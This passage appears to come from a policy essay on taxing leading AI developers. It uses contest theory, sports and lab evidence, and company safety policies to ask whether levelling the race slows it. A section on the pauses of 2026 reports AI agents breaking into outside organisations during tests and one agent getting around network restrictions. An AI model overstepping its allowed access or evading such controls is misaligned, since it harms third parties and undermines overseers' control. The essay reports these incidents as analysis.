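| 1.5 | 74% | 39.7 | 37.5 |
| 1.75 | 77% | 37.9 | 43.8 |
| 2 | 80% | 37.5 | 50.0 |

Taxing the leader to parity slows the race when r is below about 1.56 and speeds it up when r is higher. At that value, a developer that puts in twice as much effort as its rival wins about three times in four. The range of values between the two cases is so small that nobody could say with confidence which one describes frontier AI.

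Gan's arrival-date contest offers one way to guess. His model would have the same form as this one if every doubling of effort brought a developer's finish forward by the same number of months. At his value of decisiveness, the parity tax would then raise total effort only if a doubling saved more than 14 months. That is a lot in a race he expects to last 18 months, so on his numbers the tax would probably slow the race. But people who expect the winner to take everything would choose a higher value of decisiveness.

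### What the government does with the money

In these examples, neither contestant receives the tax revenue. The effect on effort changes if the government gives it to the laggard. Mealem and Nitzan (2014), in *Equity and effectiveness of optimal taxation in contests under an all-pay auction*, considered an organiser who taxes one contestant's prize and uses the revenue to enlarge the other's. The organiser gets the most effort by making the prize worth the same to both.

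For example, say the leader values the prize at 100, the laggard values it at 50, and each unit of effort costs either of them 1. A tax of 25 on the leader if it wins and a subsidy of 25 to the laggard if it wins make the prize worth 75 to each. Each then wins half the time, so the tax covers the subsidy on average. Total effort doubles from 37.5 to 75 in the all-pay auction. In the lottery contest it rises from 33.3 to 37.5, although a tax on the leader alone would have lowered it.

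The American bills of 2026 would spend their revenue outside the race. Spending it on computing power for smaller developers would be much closer to Mealem and Nitzan's scheme. People who support the tax to slow AI development should therefore be wary of this use of the revenue, even though it appeals to people who worry about concentrated power.

A related case is the luxury tax that several American sports leagues charge teams whose payrolls exceed a limit. *The Effect of Luxury Taxes on Competitive Balance* (Dietl, Lang and Werner, 2008) models such a tax. In the model, the tax makes the league more balanced and raises the total that clubs pay in salaries. A higher rate even raises the profits of large-market clubs.

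### Caps on spending

A very steep top bracket works much like a cap. Suppose the two developers in the lottery contest pay no tax on their first 15 units and a tax of 1 on every unit after that. The leader, which would put in 22.2 units without the tax, stops at 15 because the next unit would cost it 2, including the tax, and bring in only about 1.65. The laggard puts in 12.4, and the total falls from 33.3 to 27.4. A ban on training above 15 units would produce the same efforts.

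In an all-pay auction, a cap can have a perverse effect. The debate began in 1998, when Che and Gale, in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, studied two lobbyists competing for a favour from a politician who gives it to whoever contributes more. Their results carry over to the two developers with costs of 1 and 2:

| Cap on each developer's effort | Total effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
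| None, or between 25 and 50 | 37.5 | 75% |
| 24 | 48 | 50% |
| 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% |

Without a cap, the leader can always outbid the laggard, who often gives up. A cap of 24 on effort applies to both, but only the leader is worse off. The laggard can now match the leader's maximum effort at a cost of 48 and win half the time. That chance of winning is worth 50, so both put in 24. Total effort falls below its uncapped level only if the cap is under 18.75.

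A cap can also bring in new competitors. A third developer with a cost of 2.2 would stay out of the uncapped auction, but under a cap of 15, all three developers would put in 15, for a total of 45. Che and Gale point out that limits on individual research spending could raise total research spending and shorten the time to an innovation, the outcome that supporters of a cap on training runs most want to avoid.

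The direct evidence that a cap raises total spending is weak. Che and Gale note that real spending on congressional elections doubled between 1976 and 1992, after the United States had capped campaign contributions, but they concede that much else changed in those years and that donors could get around the limits. Matĕjka, Onderstal and de Waegenaere (2002) also raise a theoretical objection in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*. They agree that a lower cap can raise spending in a particular contest, but a government has to set the cap before it knows how much each side wants to win, and they find that a lower cap always reduces expected spending.

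A tax schedule, unlike a ban, lets developers exceed the limit if they pay. In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Kaplan and Wettstein (2006) studied such caps, citing baseball's luxury tax as an example. Their two contestants face the same costs and differ only in how much they value the prize. They found that the cap lowers effort but leaves each contestant's average outlay and chance of winning unchanged.

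Each contestant is in effect choosing how much money to spend. Because both face the same tax schedule, whoever spends more still produces more effort. The tax reduces how much effort a given sum buys but does not otherwise change the contest. If one contestant values the prize at 100 and the other at 50, and a tax doubles the cost of effort for both, total spending stays at 37.5, total effort falls to 18.75, and the stronger contestant still wins 75% of the time.

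A tax schedule based on size is the same for every developer. If developers differ only in how much they want to win, the tax slows the race without helping anyone catch up, so it doesn't handicap the leader.

In their reply, Che and Gale found that when rivals have different costs, a monetary fine still does not level the contest if the stronger side's advantage is that it raises money more easily, because it can raise the money for the fine just as easily. A penalty that adds the same cost to both sides does level the contest, because it raises the lower-cost side's costs by a larger proportion.

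Both cases could apply to AI developers. A tax on compute leaves the frontrunner's advantage intact if that advantage comes from cheaper capital or from getting more capability out of each FLOP. But if the frontrunner gets its chips at half the price its rival pays, a fixed charge per FLOP takes away part of the advantage. In the all-pay example, a charge of 1 per unit on both developers raises their unit costs from 1 and 2 to 2 and 3. The laggard's chance of winning rises from 25% to 33%, and total outlay rises from 50 to 66.7.

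Che and Gale's result concerns that total outlay, which includes the penalty. In this example, total outlay rises while effort falls from 37.5 to 27.8. Critics would therefore be wrong to cite their reply as proof that a levelling tax speeds up a race, since developers can spend more in total while doing less work.

A tax with brackets lies between these cases. If both developers pay nothing extra on their first 25 units and a charge of 1 on each unit after that, the leader's average effort falls from 25 to 22.9 and the laggard's rises from 12.5 to 14.2, so the total barely changes, from 37.5 to 37.2. If the charge starts at 35 units instead, the total is 38.4. Raising the total to 50 therefore requires a tax that, unlike a tax on size, falls on one developer whatever its rival does.

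The handicap can even fall on the challenger. *Caps on Political Contributions, Monetary Penalties and Politician Preferences* (Pastine and Pastine, 2009) models a politician who prefers one lobbyist. The other lobbyist has to contribute more to win, so it reaches the cap first, and the cap helps the preferred lobbyist. In this model, a cap with fines always changes the outcome, and a stricter cap can raise total contributions. Likewise, if customers prefer their current developer, a challenger may need a larger training run to win them over, and would then pay the higher tax rate.

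### Shutting the leader out

A high enough tax drives the frontrunner out of the race. In 1993, Michael Baye, Dan Kovenock and Casper de Vries showed that an organiser who wants the most effort from an all-pay auction may do best to exclude the strongest contestant. If three developers have costs of 1, 2 and 2.2, only the two strongest compete, and total effort is 37.5. If the government excludes the strongest, the other two are almost evenly matched, and total effort rises to 43.4.

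With two developers, a tax that overshot by raising the leader's cost from 1 to 4 cut total effort to 18.8. If there is a third developer with a cost of 2.2, the same tax makes the leader drop out, the third developer takes its place, and total effort is again 43.4. In the all-pay auction, even a punitive tax on a single leader may therefore fail to slow the race if two of its rivals are close to each other.

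Exclusion raises total effort only if the remaining contestants are well matched. If the third developer's cost were 2.5, the remaining developers would together produce 36 units of effort, slightly less than before the exclusion.

In a lottery contest, excluding the leader cuts total effort from 38.5, when all three developers take part, to 23.8. Hanming Fang proved in 2002 that an organiser can never raise total effort by excluding contestants under the plain-shares rule. Franke and colleagues later found that discouraging strong contestants doesn't raise it even when the organiser can set the weights. So decisiveness again determines whether removing the leader would slow the others or make them race.

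### Races that last several rounds

All of these contests end after one move. Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied patent races with many steps, in which a firm's progress depends on luck as well as spending. They found in 1987 that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows.

For example, two equal developers each need two breakthroughs to win a prize of 100. In each round, they compete for the next breakthrough under the plain-shares rule, and effort costs each of them 1.

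| Breakthroughs so far | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Total effort in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 16.4 | 32.8 |
| One to nil | 14.1 | 4.7 | 18.8 |
| One each | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

When the two competitors have one breakthrough each, they compete for the whole prize. Each puts in 25 and can expect a net gain of 25. When one is ahead, the laggard can win only the chance to draw level, which is worth 25. The leader has 75 at stake, the difference between winning the prize and falling back to level. Both therefore have less at stake than when they have one breakthrough each, and the laggard nearly gives up.

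If a government triples the cost of effort for whichever developer is ahead, each developer puts in 6.3 when the score is one to nil, and the round's total falls from 18.8 to 12.5. But the laggard's chance of drawing level rises from 25% to 50%, which makes an all-out final round twice as likely. Average total effort from this round onward rises from 31.3 to 37.5. In a race with several rounds, a tax on the leader can therefore raise total effort even under the plain-shares rule.

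Whether the tax raises or lowers total effort depends on whether the developers expected it. If they knew about it from the start, getting ahead would be worth less, and their effort in the first round would fall from 32.8 to 18.8. Over the whole race, average total effort would fall from 64.1 to 56.3. The example supports the claim that most of the slowing happens before anyone pays the tax. It also suggests that the worst time to introduce such a tax without warning is when one developer has just pulled ahead.

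Philippe Aghion and colleagues built a similar idea into models of whole industries. In these models, firms with equally good technology innovate to escape competition with each other, while a laggard has less reason to catch up if tough competition would then reduce its profits. Their 2005 paper on British listed companies between 1973 and 1994 found that innovation, measured by patents, first rose with competition and then fell. The rise was stronger in industries where firms were technologically close.

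That study measures competition by how hard it is to earn a profit margin, so the data don't show what happens when a government narrows the gap between the leader and its rivals. Most of the companies were also in ordinary manufacturing, where a firm can stay in second place for decades. Still, the study supports the critics' belief that evenly matched rivals push each other hardest, at least where each can expect to stay in business.

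### Evidence from sport and experiments

The best-known field evidence comes from golf. In *Quitters Never Win* (2011), Jennifer Brown compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, in the years when he was far better than everyone else. She reported that other highly ranked players took about 0.8 more strokes over a tournament when he was playing. That is less than a third of one percent of a typical score, though it could move a player down several places. Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman re-examined the evidence in 2014, criticised her method and did not find the effect.

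The golf evidence covers only how weaker players respond to a favourite. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (Brox and Goller, 2024) measures how both stronger and weaker players respond to a gap in ability, using 4,776 professional darts matches played between 2010 and 2020 by more than 400 players. Darts suits the question because neither player can interfere with the other's throws. The paper measures performance by the average three-dart score over each player's first nine darts in every leg, before tactics matter. It measures the gap in ability from the players' averages over the previous two years, and relies on the tournament draw to match strong and weak players more or less at random.

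As the theory predicts, weaker players did worse when the gap in ability was wider. When the ratio of the two players' abilities rose by 0.05, a typical amount of variation, the weaker player's average fell by about 0.75 points. Opponents usually differed by about 5 points.

The stronger player should also have eased off, but instead did about 0.25 points better. The improvement was about 0.6 points in the first half of the match and disappeared in the second. Brox and Goller suggest that favourites play worse under the pressure of a close match, or dread losing to someone much weaker. The average of the two players' scores fell slightly as the gap grew, but not by enough to rule out chance.

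The same matches contain a natural handicap, because the player who throws first has an advantage. The players decide who starts by each throwing one dart at the centre of the board. After allowing for ability, Brox and Goller found that favourites were about 7 percentage points less likely to win when the weaker player started. The weaker player's average rose by about 0.7 points, while the favourite's did not change measurably. The head start seemed to help weaker players most when the gap in ability was large.

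A developer that eases off saves billions, whereas a darts player saves nothing by throwing badly, so the favourites' continued effort is weak evidence that a comfortable AI frontrunner would keep spending. The weaker players' discouragement is probably a better guide, because a laggard with little chance of winning has the same reason to give up and would also save money by doing so.

Laboratory and classroom evidence also suggests that mild levelling can raise effort. Caterina Calsamiglia, Jörg Franke and Pedro Rey-Biel (2013) ran a tournament between pairs of children from two similar schools, only one of which had trained its pupils in Sudoku. The children solved puzzles for a prize, and in some tournaments the untrained child received a bonus to make up for the lack of practice. The bonus didn't significantly reduce either group's performance, and many children did better with it. About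 half the winners in the tournaments with a bonus came from the untrained school, and the winners' average performance fell only a little.

Other results are less encouraging for levelling. In an auction experiment that Brox and Goller cite, favouring the weaker bidder made that bidder try harder, but the stronger bidder's less aggressive bidding cancelled the gain. They also cite a study of commercial logo contests, which found that some competition made designers more creative but very intense competition made them less creative.

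All of these handicaps adjust the score or the starting position, so the contestants keep the resources they would have spent. They are evidence about the score rule, which raises effort in both the lottery contest and the all-pay auction, but they are weak evidence about a tax that takes half of the leader's budget.

Formula One directly limits how much aerodynamic testing each team can do. From 2022, the leading team received 70% of a standard allowance of wind-tunnel runs and computer simulations of airflow, the second team 75%, and so on up to 115% for the tenth. The average across the ten teams was 92.5%, so the rule favoured the weaker teams and also cut total testing. Red Bull still won 21 of the 22 races in 2023, even though the sport had cut its allowance to 63% for breaking a separate spending limit. McLaren won the team title in 2024 and again in 2025, when it had the smallest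 allowance.

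## Whether developers use a lead to be more careful

Contest models measure how hard developers race but not how carefully. The objection to levelling assumes that a developer who is months ahead will spend some of that time on testing or waiting. But the leader could also use that time to get further ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it has no reason to, because a lead is useful there only for taking more safety precautions. Other models give the leader more of a choice, and there is now some evidence from an experiment and from developers themselves about how they use a lead.

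### A leader that can stop and wait

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant rate slower than full speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, but only while either firm is above the threshold. Stopping work doesn't remove the danger until the threshold catches up.

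A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Let α be the rate at which a year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profit, and β the smaller rate at which a year of its rival's work lowers it. Let g be the speed of the threshold as a fraction of full speed. If both firms race instead of keeping to the threshold, each one's profit grows faster by

(1 − g)(α − β)

A leader whose rival will race whatever happens faces a different choice. If it alone slows to the threshold's pace, its profit grows more slowly by

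(1 − g)α

Fudenberg and Koh show that if the risk of disaster is constant whenever a firm is above the threshold, these two rates are the dividing lines between racing and restraint. If the risk grows with the distance above the threshold, an average replaces the constant risk. With invented values of 30% for α, 20% for β and 0.5 for g, the dividing lines are 5% and 15% a year.

When the risk is below 5% a year, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing only its own plan, and tied firms can't keep to the threshold indefinitely. Between 5% and 15%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 15%, only pacing is.

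In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races. The leader may keep racing until it is some distance above the threshold, but then it pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. Firms that are level with each other pause if they are not too far above the threshold, and once the threshold reaches them, they advance at the same pace as it does. If they are too far above the threshold, they race, because waiting would cost them too much profit and leave them in danger while they waited.

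For example, a leader exactly at the threshold might face a risk of 6% a year above it and have a discount rate of 15%. Racing forever is worth about 9.1 times the leader's current annual profit, however large its lead. Keeping to the threshold lets the rival catch up, after which both firms pace safely. If the lead is three months of full-speed work, keeping to the threshold is worth 9.5 times annual profit, so the leader slows down. If the lead is twelve months, the leader's profit would shrink for two years while the rival caught up. Keeping to the threshold is then worth only 8.4 times annual profit, so the leader races.

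| Risk a year above the threshold | Equilibria | Largest lead at which a leader at the threshold will pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Racing | None |
| 6% | Racing or pacing | 6 months |
| 8% | Racing or pacing | 19 months |
| 12% | Racing or pacing | 52 months |
| 16% | Pacing | Any lead |

A bigger lead makes the leader less willing to slow down, because it has more to lose by letting its rival catch up. Critics of the tax assume the opposite. Narrowing the lead makes no difference at a 4% risk, when the leader races anyway, or at 16%, when a leader at the threshold paces anyway. At the risks in between, narrowing the lead can make a racing leader pace, and Fudenberg and Koh prove that it never makes a pacing leader race. The same is true above the threshold. With a 6% risk, level firms pause if they are up to 5.4 months of work above the threshold, but a leader with a three-month lead pauses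 only if it is up to 2.6 months above.

All of this requires each firm to expect restraint from the other. Between the two dividing lines, both firms can also end up racing, with the leader knowing that its rival will never slow down. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows until its rival draws level and then races again earns 1.5% less than one that races throughout. Narrowing the gap doesn't make these firms slow down, since they race at any distance.

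When risk is above the higher line, a lead does make the leader more cautious, as critics describe. Even against a rival that always races, the leader gains by keeping to the threshold for a while and speeding up again before the rival catches it. A six-month lead would let it do this for up to a year, and a tax that halved the lead would halve that time. But at that level of risk, the two firms can also keep to the threshold indefinitely when neither has a lead.

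A tax could change α as well as the lead. A flat tax on profits has no effect in this model, because it takes the same share at any speed. But suppose the rate rose with capability, so that a year of full-speed work raised after-tax profit by 27% instead of 30%. The dividing lines would fall from 5% and 15% to 3.5% and 13.5%, and firms could sustain pacing at lower levels of risk.

Secrecy tempts firms to speed up, so two evenly matched firms facing a 6% risk keep to the threshold only if each learns within about a year what the other has built. A tax on training runs might help a little, since developers would have to report their compute.

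The threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so a leader in this model can't use its lead to do safety research. This omission favours the tax, because the developer with the most capable AI may be the best placed to study what such systems do wrong, and a comfortable lead may make that work possible. If a tax on the leader slowed the threshold's rise from 0.5 to 0.4 of full speed, the dividing lines would rise to 6% and 18%, and firms facing a risk of 5.5% could no longer sustain pacing.

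### What a desperate laggard does to the leader

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the laggard races but can't take a bigger gamble than the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two rival states and let the laggard take a bigger gamble. How the leader uses its lead then depends on whether it expects the laggard to gamble.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a new technology, and in every period it has some chance of reaching the next level. A state at the top level has mastered the technology and wins safely. Before that, it can wait, deploy a version as powerful as its knowledge allows, or deploy a version one level weaker. The more powerful version carries a high risk of a disaster that hits both states. The weaker one is safer but more likely to achieve nothing. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster, and −e if it loses,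 where e is the enmity between the states.

The next table gives the total risk of disaster over the race. The figures don't appear in the paper but come from solving its model for the safest equilibrium, assuming a state has a 25% chance of learning the next level in each period. Deploying the most powerful version a state can build has a 25% risk of disaster, and deploying one level below that has a 5% risk. The level-two version fails harmlessly 5% of the time.

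| How often the level-one version fails harmlessly | Enmity | Risk with one state behind | Risk with both at level two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 3.7% | 8.7% |
| 30% | 0.3 | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 26.5% | 6.8% |

The first row shows the case that critics of the tax have in mind, in which the leader uses its lead to be careful. The laggard's technology is too poor to be worth deploying, so the leader can wait in the hope of mastering its own. If the laggard catches up, each state deploys the safer version before the other can win, and the risk more than doubles.

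In the last row, the laggard expects to lose if it waits, and its technology works often enough to be worth a gamble. The leader knows this and deploys its most powerful version first, with a 25% risk of disaster, so that the laggard probably never gets the chance. Here the lead makes both states reckless. If the laggard catches up, it has an even chance of winning with the safer version, and neither state gambles.

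Only enmity changes between the last two rows, from 0.3 to 0.4. Nobody could measure hostility between two governments that finely, let alone between OpenAI and Anthropic. Enmity is probably lower between companies than between hostile states, which would put developers nearer the first two rows, where the effect is small or favours the critics. But a developer whose investors will abandon it unless it catches up soon is more like the laggard in the last row.

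### An experiment with pairs of players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. Each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

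The player ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split it. Only a winner who had played unsafe could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The rules give a leader good reason to be careful. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to win by 9.5 steps to 9. Even in the 90% group, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback. Further unsafe moves add risk and gain the leader only slightly higher pay each round.

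The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected players to choose safe development more often with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. In the main analysis, which covers 338 participants from the second round onwards, players in both the 60% and 90% groups chose unsafe development about 56% of the time. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, did so 64% of the time.

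They then looked for patterns they had not predicted, and the clearest was imitation. When both players were in an average position and a player had just played safe, that player's odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

The pattern that matters for the tax is weaker. In one regression, each extra step ahead was associated with 26% lower odds of playing unsafe (coefficient −0.296; p = 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). When the researchers left out each player's first move, the association was smaller and not significant (coefficient −0.238; p = 0.113).

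Even the significant result applies only after rounds in which both players chose safe. For other rounds, combining it with the regression's other coefficients gives a different answer.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of playing unsafe for each step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

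Players who had just played safe were more careful when they were ahead, while those who had just played unsafe were, if anything, less careful. In simpler regressions that averaged over these cases, being ahead had no significant effect. Part of the problem is that unsafe moves put players ahead, so habitually reckless players are often leading. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the results are associations and don't isolate the effect of one round on the next. This evidence doesn't fully support their paper's title.

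If −0.296 is the true effect, though, a tax that narrows the gap between two players makes the leader less careful and the laggard more careful. If both would play unsafe half the time when tied, a two-step gap lowers the leader's rate to 36% and raises the laggard's to 64%. Cutting the gap to one step changes those rates to 43% and 57%. In both cases, the two players together average exactly one unsafe choice per round.

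Whether that exchange is worth making depends on whose carelessness is more dangerous. If only the leader's system is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, the tax has shifted carelessness to the one developer that could cause it. If the laggard is only a few months behind, its systems will soon be just as dangerous, and making it less desperate does about as much good as keeping the leader from feeling threatened. Imitation complicates this comparison, because an unsafe move by either developer tends to prompt one by the other.

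The experiment also differs from the real race in ways that affect caution. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Leads came from the players' own choices, not random assignment, and the prize was £2.

### What Anthropic promised to do with a lead

Anthropic, a leading developer, has put the critics' assumption into its own rules. Earlier versions of its safety policy committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

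Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

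The policy also allows for restraint without a lead. According to an appendix on competitors, which was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July, the company aims to follow its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them too. This is close to the pacing equilibrium, in which evenly matched firms hold back together, and a tax that narrowed the lead would not interfere with it.

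The policy is weak evidence of how a leader behaves. It describes what Anthropic would do in a situation that the company says "has not yet arisen", and Anthropic decides whether its lead is significant. It can also change the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments. He accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that they were binding.

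A promise to pause only when ahead may also be self-defeating. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic changed its rules partly because the old ones gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability. Such a declaration would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. A company that has to pause whenever it has a significant lead has the same kind of incentive to decide that its lead is not significant.

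A tax would have had little effect on Anthropic's promise in 2026, when there was no significant lead to remove. It would matter if it kept Anthropic from ever getting far enough ahead for the promise to apply.

### OpenAI's year in front

The closest thing to a real test is OpenAI's lead with GPT-4, which held first place on Epoch AI's index for almost a year after its release. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. It had no close rival for most of that time. The long testing period fits the view of the tax's critics that developers use a lead to be more careful.

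OpenAI's conduct after the release fits their view less well. In July 2023, it promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. The team never received it, according to Fortune's sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024), and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Other developers were catching up by then, but OpenAI had been clearly ahead for most of the time since it made the promise.

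Testing got shorter as the race got closer. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), Criddle reported in the Financial Times that testers who once had months to examine a new model now had days. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Developers were also releasing models more often by 2025, and many of the new models were smaller advances than GPT-4 had been. The growth of the market after ChatGPT would have put pressure on OpenAI to shorten testing even if it had kept its lead. Still, this is the best evidence from the industry that a lead makes developers more careful, at least before a release.

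### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training, although neither had a clear lead. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026).

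Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. It later said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, covering other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), linked this pause to an agent that had got around network restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

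These pauses count against the strongest version of the critics' argument, that a close race keeps developers from pausing. In June, OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models had been only about a week apart on public scores. OpenAI paused only some of its work, so it lost less than two weeks of progress, but it still risked losing first place. Anthropic also paused, although its policy no longer required it to unless it had a significant lead.

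But both companies stopped after something had gone wrong. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has reasons to stop regardless of its place in the race, including lawsuits, regulators, customers who might leave, and the need to fix the fault before the same thing happens again. Critics of the tax are more concerned with precautions that a developer takes before any incident, such as an extra month of testing that may find nothing. The pauses are poor evidence about such precautions, and the incidents suggest that both companies had taken too few.

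The two companies also slowed down within weeks of each other, as evenly matched firms do in the pacing equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh note that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities, and that the heads of other leading developers soon supported him. But each company attributed its pause to its own incidents, and neither said it had stopped because the other had. Both released new flagship models in November, so any delay in bringing new models to market was short.

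On public measures, no developer was six months ahead of its nearest rival in 2026, so there is no comparison case for these pauses. A developer with that lead might have stopped for longer after the same incidents, or it might have fixed the fault and started again after two weeks.

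## How the design of the tax decides who is handicapped

A tax can change how the frontrunner behaves only if the frontrunner pays it. The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 suggested that the frontrunner might not, since the hypothetical schedule would have charged xAI $1bn and OpenAI nothing. This problem may be specific to 2025 or may persist, depending on how closely capability follows the size of the training run and how easily developers can shrink their runs to avoid the tax.

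### Whether the largest run belongs to the frontrunner

OpenAI used to spend about 100 times as much training compute on each new generation of GPT as on the one before. But GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training if the old pattern had held. OpenAI would owe $3bn on a run of that size under the invented schedule.

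OpenAI could use a smaller run because post-training had improved. The techniques behind reasoning models made extra post-training so useful that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once took $200m of pre-training and $2m of post-training now takes $20m of pre-training and the same $2m of post-training. A tax on the training run would lose 89% of its base, though the model is no worse. The tenfold figure is rough and varies with the test.

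The gap in compute between the largest training runs and the best models had been growing for some time. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs grew fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, one of the larger runs, did not clearly beat its competitors.

Epoch AI expected the gap to close because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon rival pre-training compute. It thought GPT-6 would then probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't easily check whether that happened. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their most resource-intensive systems. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the average score on an index of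 developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with compute among the main omissions. Researchers can still estimate compute, but Epoch AI's table had no estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. A tax authority could demand the figures and so still collect the tax, but legislators would have to vote on the brackets without knowing which developers the brackets would affect.

Over longer periods, size is probably a better guide. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford a given level of performance, and every developer gets more performance for its money. The biggest spenders therefore reach new capabilities first and stay ahead while others catch up to their earlier results. This assumes that all developers have the same methods, which was not true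 when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and that extra performance remains useful. If useful performance has a ceiling, the biggest spenders gradually lose their lead. A very steep top tax bracket could have a similar effect by holding back the largest training runs while smaller developers keep improving.

A tax on all of a developer's research compute would track its research effort more closely than a tax on its final training run. Epoch AI estimates, with some uncertainty, that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5bn in 2024 to about $9bn in 2025, even though the final run for its flagship model shrank. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* draws on press reports that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic use the same kinds of chips to serve customers, so the tax authority would have to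 separate research use from customer use. It would also tax safety experiments unless it could tell them apart from other research.

### How developers could shrink the taxed run

Heim and Koessler consider compute thresholds hard to circumvent, because a developer that uses less compute generally gets a weaker model. They regard better training methods as gradual progress rather than evasion. A tax that aims to slow development is meant to produce weaker models. But the methods behind reasoning models offered a tenfold saving in compute within about a year, and a tax would increase the incentive to find similar savings.

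Improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as a five- to thirtyfold increase in training compute, according to Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. At the bottom of that range, a model trained with one unit of compute and then improved could match an unimproved model trained with five. The larger run would cost $5bn plus $1bn in tax, and the smaller one $1bn with no tax. Choosing the smaller run would save a developer $4bn without the tax and $5bn with it, so the tax makes an existing incentive a quarter stronger.

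Developers can also replace training with more computation at the time of use. Suppose a two-unit model performs as well as a four-unit one if it works longer on each question, at an extra cost of a tenth of a cent per answer. Without a tax, the smaller model is cheaper overall if it gives fewer than 2 trillion answers over its life. The tax adds $0.5bn to the saving from training the smaller model, which raises that limit to 2.5 trillion. Developers with few customers could avoid the tax this way most easily, while a frontrunner with very many users would be more likely to train the bigger model and pay the tax.

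A developer might train a four-unit model, keep it private and sell a half-unit model distilled from it, meaning trained on its outputs. If the tax applied only to models on sale, the developer would owe nothing. To prevent this, the law would have to tax every training run, whether or not it led to a product. Rivals can also distil the frontrunner's public models and get some of their capability from small, untaxed runs, even though the frontrunner paid tax on the originals.

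A recital of the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data toward a model's total. Epoch AI asks, but doesn't settle, whether the total should also include the compute used to train the larger model that generated the data. If that compute counted, a start-up that trained its model on some purchased GPT-6 answers could fall in the top tax bracket.

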